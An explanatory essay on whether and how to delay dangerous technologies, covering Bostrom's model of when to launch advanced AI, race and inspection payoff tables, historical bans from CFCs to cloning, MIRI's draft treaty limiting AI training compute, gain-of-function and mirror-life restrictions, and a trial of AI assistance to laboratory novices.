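If delay does nothing for safety, Bostrom's model and a concern for humanity's survival both favour launching AI at once, even with a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone. They diverge once research cuts the risk by more than about 0.4 per cent a year. At a 10 per cent yearly reduction, the best time to launch under Bostrom's model is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, while someone concerned with humanity's survival would wait until it was below 1 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* examines a similar trade-off and suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher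 risk.

Bostrom's results also depend on how impatient people are. If people alive now discount later years of their lives by 3 per cent a year, the distant centuries that superintelligence might give them matter less. The best delay in the 10 per cent case then rises from eight months to 2.6 years. When the initial risk is 50 per cent and research reduces it by 1 per cent a year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, impatient people want to reach it sooner, and launching immediately is best again.

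Nobody knows how fast safety research would reduce the risk. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after researchers get a finished system to test. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after human-level AI exists, 25 per cent for the following year, and 5 per cent for the five years after that. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rapid progress does. With an initial risk of 80 per cent, it lasts a little over six years. His advice to hurry towards human-level AI and then pause briefly therefore depends on a guess about when safety research will be most productive. If researchers could make most of the progress with weaker systems, an earlier pause would be better.

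### Whose interests, and which interests

The best launch date differs even among people alive now. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom adds that people in poverty or misery have less to lose and more to gain. He thinks society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers recommend.

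In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so an early launch should appeal to him more than to most people if only his own lifespan mattered. But he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

Several readers of the version posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that people care about more than how long and how well they live, and also want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. One reader pointed out that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for distant generations, since they have fewer children than ever and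 keep burning cheap fossil fuels.

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it was worth studying separately as one part of a more complicated ethics. He had made the same distinction in 2003, so the two papers disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. The 2003 paper counts everyone who might ever live, while the later one counts only people who already exist.

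Most people probably hold a view between the two, and even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference to how long they would wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Someone who valued humanity's survival as much as their own chance of living 1,400 years would wait about seven years instead of eight months.

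## What enforcing a halt would take

Working out the best length for a delay is useful only if somebody can impose one. Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that anybody can, because they think states and companies won't stop voluntarily and forcing them would take mass surveillance. Whether they are right depends on why people build a technology, how many people can build it, and how easily others can see them doing it.

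### Why nobody wants to stop first

In chapter 8, "Unstoppable Incentives", Suleyman and Bhaskar start with national pride and strategic fear. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player of the board game Go, in Wuzhen, China. They call this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The Chinese government soon announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Scientists' careers depend on publishing, so methods spread quickly. Companies want profit, and one forecast has AI adding $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Many people hope new technology will solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Researchers also want glory, which Suleyman and Bhaskar think most accounts underrate.

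A government acting alone can weaken several of these incentives. A company has little reason to build something it can't legally sell, and few scientists would risk prison for a discovery they couldn't publish. But no domestic law removes the fear of a foreign rival. Suleyman and Bhaskar observe that each country assumes the others are already racing and so joins in, which makes the assumption true. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* warns that describing AI as a race makes people more afraid of being left behind. It adds that the American and Soviet space race also helped bring about the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

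Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. Both would most like everyone to hold back, and both would least like to hold back alone. In this table of invented values, A's comes first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by holding back if it is sure that B will hold back, and by building if it is sure that B will build. If it is unsure, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Two countries that both want restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

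Now suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering a secret project early enough for the other country to restart its own. Both countries then end up building, which is worth 1 to each. The average values become:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| **A builds** | 1.2, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

A should now hold back if it thinks B has more than a 10 per cent chance of complying. Inspections make cheating less rewarding, but most of the improvement comes from making the honest country much less likely to be the only one holding back.

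Some governments may think that having the only advanced AI would be the best outcome, worth 4 instead of 2. Without inspections, such a government should build advanced AI no matter what it expects its rival to do, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma. With the same inspectors as before, cheating while its rival complies is worth only 1.6 on average. The government should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is more than one in eight.

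Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, denies that anyone could win such a race. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, so in principle all governments should be able to agree on a ban. That is persuasive if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that trusts its own engineers to control it will still be tempted to build it. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states, but he doesn't propose a way for its members to check on one another.

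### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

Suleyman and Bhaskar use the Ottoman Empire as an example of failed containment. In the familiar story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the languages of Islam in 1485, on pain of death, and Selim I repeated the ban in 1515. Religious scholars and manuscript copyists supposedly supported the bans. Ahmed III permitted printing in 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

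Historians now doubt most of this. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, nobody has found a copy of either ban. Blair (2023) reports that a former student, the historian Kathryn Schwartz, traced the claim to a 1584 book by the French traveller André Thevet, who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. Schwartz could confirm only two of the four decrees that later writers mention. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books, and the other was the permission of 1727. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that the story appealed to European scholars who wanted to explain why the Ottomans seemed inferior.

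The empire also had printing presses all along. Jewish exiles from Spain opened Hebrew presses in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. The permission of 1727 did not lead to the rush of books we would expect if a ban had been holding back eager Muslim readers. Ayalon counts only 24 titles printed under the permission in Istanbul by 1800, in about 13,000 copies. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles and at least 15 million copies by 1500.

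Ayalon thinks Ottoman Muslims had little use for mass-produced books, partly because they valued hearing a text read aloud. He calls such explanations tentative, since Ottoman writers hardly mentioned printing. Weak demand may not be the only explanation. The first Muslim printer, Ibrahim Müteferrika, could not print religious books, which might have sold better, and some religious scholars probably objected to his press.

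Suleyman and Bhaskar therefore can't use the Ottoman case to show that bans fail, because there was probably no ban. Tokugawa Japan, which did restrict firearms, is a better test. The Ottoman case does suggest that a useful invention can spread very slowly where few people want it, but that is little help in restraining AI, which many people want.

### Bans that held

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is probably the most successful ban on a widely used technology. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Every country eventually joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

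Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs, because people wanted cold food and didn't care which gas cooled it. Production was also concentrated in a few companies, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The number of producers matters because a complete ban needs all of them to comply. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 90 per cent with two producers but only 8 per cent with fifty. DuPont resisted regulation for years before supporting international limits, and it could expect to sell the replacements.

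The treaty also gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the move away from CFCs.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The cheating went undetected for several years, but the producers could not hide the gas once scientists looked for it, and the ozone layer could survive the delay.

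Restrictions on human reproductive cloning seem to have worked despite being incomplete. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States never passed a national ban. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed one in 2002 but never produced proof.

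Weak demand probably did more than the law to prevent human cloning. Infertile couples have other treatments, and cloning is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in humans would mean many miscarriages and sick babies. A doctor who wanted fame would also have to announce the birth, and a DNA test could then confirm the crime. Someone who didn't want publicity might escape notice, so the ban may have held slightly less well than it seems. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

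Suleyman and Bhaskar treat nuclear weapons as a partial exception to their rule that technology spreads. Nine countries have them, and no terrorist group is known to. According to survival8's chapter summary, *The Real Problem Isn’t Invention. It’s Containment (Ch3)* (2026), they attribute this to the weapons' cost and complexity, the obvious horror of using them, treaties and luck. Cost has especially limited their spread, because building a bomb requires a large industrial programme that other governments can look for.

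### If anyone could build a nuclear bomb

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough.

In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard discovers a simple way to build a nuclear bomb in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will try to guess the reason. Once a few cities have been destroyed, officials might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, which the bomb requires. They would pay informers, raid homes and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls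 this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down until nobody is capable of building another bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and governments can't reliably cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

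Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment could deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still succeed. Police would have to stop about 99.99 per cent to bring the expected number of successes below one. Bostrom guesses that persuading half of the would-be destroyers to give up would cut the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might be so powerful that even one attacker would be too many.

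Since nobody would know in advance who the 8,000 were, the police would have to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

This is how containment leads to the second branch of Suleyman's dilemma, oppression through control, which Suleyman and Bhaskar describe as "Security—at the price of freedom". They also point out that the new technologies might supply the tools to contain them, as AI does in Bostrom's example.

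Surveillance on this scale becomes necessary only if a few people can make a hugely destructive weapon from widely available materials. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain, so inspectors can monitor uranium plants rather than people's homes. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He acknowledges that the dangers of surveillance are serious but says almost nothing about them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Police powerful enough to stop 99.99 per cent of attackers could also stop nearly every attempt to remove a bad government.

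Even perfect policing would not prevent a war between states or a race to build a dangerous weapon. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need much stronger global governance to be safe from every possible invention. Like Suleyman, he rejects abandoning all technology, since permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he supports limits on especially dangerous lines of research.

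### Watching facilities or watching people

The surveillance needed to enforce a halt depends on the technology. Suppose a treaty limited AI training runs to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 8,000 of them would need a year to reach the limit. The chips would cost around $200 million and use about as much electricity as ten thousand American homes. Governments could look for a site like that in sales records, electricity data and satellite images, without reading anyone's messages.

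Such a site would shrink as training became more efficient. If training took a tenth of the computation, 800 chips would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A limit on training also would not restrict models that already exist. Anyone can copy a published model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Dangerous biology needs much less equipment. Many small laboratories have the necessary machines, and most of the methods are in scientific journals. Bostrom suggests licensing amateur biologists and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesizer. Officials would then have only a few suppliers to watch, as they did with CFCs. This would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but Bostrom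 expects it to give only partial protection, and officials would have to recover the machines that people already own.

The conditions that helped earlier bans apply unevenly:

| | CFCs | Human cloning | Largest AI training runs | Engineered viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can do it** | A small number of companies | Skilled laboratories | A small number of companies and governments | Many small laboratories |
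| **Signs of a violation** | Gas in the air | A child with a copied genome | Chips and electricity use | Few before release |
| **Demand** | Strong, but only for what CFCs did | Weak | Very strong | Almost none, but a few people are enough |
| **Substitutes** | Other gases | Fertility treatment | Smaller models, for some uses | Irrelevant to an attacker |

Inspectors could police large AI training runs much as they police CFCs, but governments are much less willing to give up the training runs. By contrast, almost every government would agree to forbid engineered viruses as weapons, and most already have, but it is hard to be sure that nobody is making one. Suleyman's fear of surveillance is therefore much better founded for biology than for AI.

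### A draft treaty for AI

The most detailed plan for halting advanced AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. MIRI's *Summary* of the plan, from May 2026, starts from the belief that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would halt dangerous advances, with no fixed end date, until development could continue without such risks. People could still use existing AI.

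Scher and colleagues would limit the computation used to train AI. Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners used them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify that every member complies. The payoff tables show why, since a country that can't check on its rivals has to rely on trust.

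The plan would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Otherwise, efficiency gains would gradually undermine the limit on computation. Research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and test parts of it on a small computer. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

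This part of the treaty would mean watching people, though far fewer than in Bostrom's panopticon, because few have the skills to advance the most powerful models. Governments already restrict what nuclear weapons designers may publish. Still, officials would be deciding which ideas in computer science people may pursue. The list of forbidden subjects might grow as chips became more powerful, and the number of people watched might grow too, since the halt has no fixed end.

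MIRI's view of the danger also calls for very strict enforcement. The illegal CFCs did limited damage because the harm grew with the amount of gas released. If one secret AI project could kill everyone, catching 80 per cent of cheats would not be enough, even though it would persuade both countries in the payoff table to comply. The treaty would have to deter nearly everyone from trying, and inspectors would have to find almost anyone who tried anyway. If a single violation would be less dangerous than MIRI thinks, weaker inspections could be acceptable.

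Scher and colleagues believe their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now. They concede, both in the earlier version of their paper and in the conference version of July 2026, that governments don't yet have the political will and that advances in AI or in how people develop it could make the agreement less effective. Each year of delay therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce.

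A smaller coalition could start enforcing a halt before every country joined. If its members controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could refuse to sell to countries that stayed out, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. But China is developing its own AI chips, and excluding it would give it another reason to hurry.

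## Holding back some technologies and speeding others

A general halt is hard to enforce partly because everyone would have to give up so much. Governments could instead delay the few lines of work most likely to cause a catastrophe, spend more to speed up technologies that protect against one, and leave the rest of science alone. This approach is called differential technological development. It is the main answer to Suleyman's dilemma because it offers some safety without stopping technological progress or watching everybody.

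### Buying time for the defence

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed holding back some technologies and speeding up others, twelve years before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the idea better known. He thought no ban on a profitable technology could be enforced completely, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. A single breach could be fatal if the technology were a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. But people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order. In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

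The order in which technologies arrive matters because the world is exposed from the time a danger appears until there is protection against it. Suppose that five years from now many people will be able to make a certain virus, that a good defence will take 15 years, and that each undefended year carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk over the ten-year gap is 9.6 per cent. If governments delay the danger by three years and bring the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk to about 3 per cent.

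But the same laboratories may develop both the dangerous technology and the defence against it. A rule that delays both by three years does not reduce the risk. If foreign laboratories ignore the rule, so that it delays the danger by only one year but the defence by three, the gap grows to twelve years and the risk to 11.4 per cent.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less risky. For example, a laboratory can use a weakened strain of bacteria. Vaccines are defensive technologies, and the gases that replaced CFCs are substitutes. Differential technology development requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives, and the paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable".

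### DNA synthesis as a test

Selective restraint works only if people can tell dangerous work from protective work in advance and can stop the dangerous kind without stopping the protective kind. The restraint must also last until the protective technology is developed. DNA synthesis meets some of these conditions better than others.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genomes of known dangerous viruses. They can easily recognise an order for a large part of the smallpox genome, but not an order for a gene that smallpox shares with harmless relatives. A vaccine developer and a terrorist might also order the same DNA, so the company has to find out who the customer is as well as what the DNA does.

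Harmful and legitimate uses of DNA synthesis are easier to separate in practice. A synthesis company can refuse one suspicious order and fill thousands of others, so a licensed vaccine laboratory can still get what it needs. This screening stops working when customers own synthesizers, unless manufacturers build the same checks into the machines.

Screening also only delays an attacker, who may eventually find a careless supplier. The delay reduces the harm of an attack only if people use the time to stockpile masks, build vaccine factories and test sewage for new viruses.

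Bostrom's list shows how hard it is to sort technologies. In 2002 he put superintelligence among those worth hastening because it could help against other dangers, though he knew it was dangerous too. By 2014 he was more worried about creating it than about doing without it. The 2002 list also includes surveillance, which makes rules easier to enforce but is also what Suleyman fears on the second branch of his dilemma.

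### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have tried selective restraint several times. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses might escape and infect people. Laboratories seem to have complied, although no law required them to.

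In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the recombinant DNA experiments paused seven months earlier could resume under safeguards. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and many would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside. The participants ruled out a few experiments altogether.

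According to ORF Middle East, the meeting's guidelines influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide and the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing those rules, which NIH issued in 1976, with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes red tape for low-risk work.

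The pause itself did very little harm, but for a few years the rules did more. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria. American rules required stricter containment than Harvard had, so the group flew to a British government laboratory at Porton Down, where contaminated samples ruined the experiment. Scientists working with a new company, Genentech, built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover. Their bacteria made human insulin that same year, and regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The rules had pushed scientists towards another method, and people with diabetes probably waited little longer because of them.

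The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, the scientists asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon review the matter. As evidence grew that the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared, NIH relaxed its rules. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and the chance to agree on precautions was worth a seven-month delay.

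The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a huge weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A voluntary pause could prevent accidents by people who wanted to avoid them, but it could not stop a state that wanted more dangerous germs.

### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

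Gain-of-function research gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists often do it to learn which natural mutations to watch for, but the same results can show others how to make a dangerous pathogen. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would stop such work for 60 days while governments considered new rules.

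The researchers stopped their experiments for a year. Journals published both studies during that time, so the pause delayed new experiments but did not keep the existing results secret. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules, and American researchers resumed soon afterwards under a new funding policy.

In 2014 US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The White House imposed the next pause that October, stopping new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air. The pause interrupted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, including work on infecting mice with MERS so that researchers could test treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system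 for reviewing proposals one by one.

The pause covered only a narrow set of changes to three kinds of virus, so most research on flu and coronaviruses continued. In 2017, while the pause was still in force, scientists published work on the MERS spike protein that later helped with Covid vaccines. The pause didn't stop that work because it didn't involve making the virus more dangerous. It is harder to say what the pause prevented. The forbidden experiments caused no pandemic, but they might not have caused one even if they had gone ahead, and laboratories without American funding were free to do them.

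### The American order of May 2025

In the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research until new safeguards were in place. Elliott (2025) reports that on 18 June NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to check all their projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that a replacement policy was due within 120 days, or by early September 2025. The government issued it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

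The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused projects would stay paused until the board existed and NIH had its own detailed rules.

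There were 40 such projects from 2025, according to a *Science* news report translated in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses themselves. As in the earlier example, stopping that work delays the defence without reducing the danger.

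Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told *Science* that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. Her point applies to any attempt to sort dangerous work from protective work in advance.

When dangerous projects are rare, even good reviewers would wrongly flag many harmless ones. Suppose a funder supports 10,000 projects, of which ten are dangerous. If reviewers recognise 95 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, they catch nine or ten dangerous projects and hold up about 500 harmless ones. These errors would be tolerable if a second review quickly corrected them, but much more damaging if flagged projects were suspended for more than a year.

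Earlier American rules relied largely on lists of pathogens, which the new policy replaces with a definition based on risk. The change has a reasonable purpose, since a list can miss a dangerous organism that nobody had thought of, but it's harder for scientists to judge whether their work could have "significant negative societal consequences" than to check whether a pathogen is on a list. The policy exempts essential medical products and allows a review within 30 days in an emergency. It also doesn't restrict purely computational research, even when it is used to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern takes part.

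Some critics would have preferred to make the research safer. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that helps detect and treat disease. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomes some of the original order's measures but warns that the order threatens research needed to prepare for pandemics. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from trying to copy the published results.

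### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop on the subject, begins with the scientists' warning.

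Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought one was at least ten years away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The danger is uncertain, since a mirror bacterium might find little it could digest and starve, but testing this would require making one.

In mirror biology, the useful work is unusually easy to separate from the dangerous work. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror-image proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, so they might make good drugs. Chemists can build them without creating anything that reproduces. In a brief published by the United Nations University, the UN's scientific advisory board rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

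The difficult cases fall between single mirror molecules and whole mirror cells. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, could make mirror drugs far more cheaply, but a mirror bacterium would also need one. The UN board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, and says regulating the enabling technologies will need more discussion.

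So far, the restraint is mostly voluntary. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that mirror life "should not be created" unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes further and denies federal money to anyone creating mirror organisms, but it doesn't forbid a company from trying with its own money. As of that month, no government had passed a law against the research, and some scientists considered a ban premature.

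Researchers have given up almost nothing in the first two years of restraint on mirror bacteria, because nobody could have made one in that time and work on mirror molecules continues. Few people want mirror bacteria, just as few want human cloning. Restraint will mean giving up more if drug companies come to want mirror ribosomes. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who are campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions before that happens.

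Protective work has also started early. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. A working detector would arrive years before mirror life itself, which is the order Bostrom recommended. It could help inspectors check that laboratories were keeping their promises, though it would not cure an infected person or save a crop.

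### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

Selective restraint in biology gains less time if AI can teach people the skills they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of this, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus involved was harmless and is used in gene therapy. A randomly chosen group could use the internet and the leading AI models, with their safety filters off. The others had only the internet.

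The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

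With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models of mid-2025 are therefore unlikely to have given novices a very large benefit, but they may have given a moderate one.

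The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that better models might not make. Advice on a screen may help less with steady hands and clean technique. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the trial didn't test what AI can do for trained biologists. It also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working alone would have to find or build.

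Results from computer-based tests are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that newer models outperform experts at solving laboratory problems in written tests. But Hong and colleagues found that models with impressive test scores made little difference in the laboratory, so higher scores don't show that a novice with a current model would succeed there. Testing that would require repeating the trial with a current model.

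Before the trial's results came in, specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent without it. In the trial, AI made no clear difference. Differential development depends on such judgements, and forecasters who overestimated the danger by this much could underestimate it with the next technology.

Scharfman and Strahle expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, since software improves more quickly than anyone can build factories and stockpiles. The Covid vaccines partly support this view, since trials and manufacturing took far longer than design. If that pattern holds, governments should fund the slow physical parts of the defence now, because better AI won't speed those up much once an outbreak has begun.

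### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman's proposals amount to a programme of differential development, although he presents them as steps towards containment. To speed up protection, he wants an "Apollo program" for safety research in AI and biology, and independent audits to check that safety measures work. He also wants to slow dangerous technologies through choke points in the supply chain and international treaties.

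The remaining six steps are meant to create people and institutions that can carry out the others. Critics should help build the technology, companies should pursue a purpose besides profit, and governments should employ enough technical experts to build and regulate it themselves. Researchers need a culture that takes safety seriously, and the public needs to demand containment. The last step is to make the other steps work together.

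Suleyman wants to use the choke points to gain time for everything else. In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, a 2023 Axios interview, he suggested applying the thinking behind the export controls on China domestically too, to limit who could develop the most powerful AI. He cited strict aircraft licensing as a success, and said he would rather act too early, and slow some innovation, than act too late. He also thought people could keep control of AI because it depends on physical things such as chips and cables.

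How long a choke point delays a country depends on how quickly people learn to manage without the missing chips. Suppose export controls leave a country with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. The country falls about two years behind. Leaving it with a hundredth would put it about four years behind, so a restriction ten times as severe adds only about two years.

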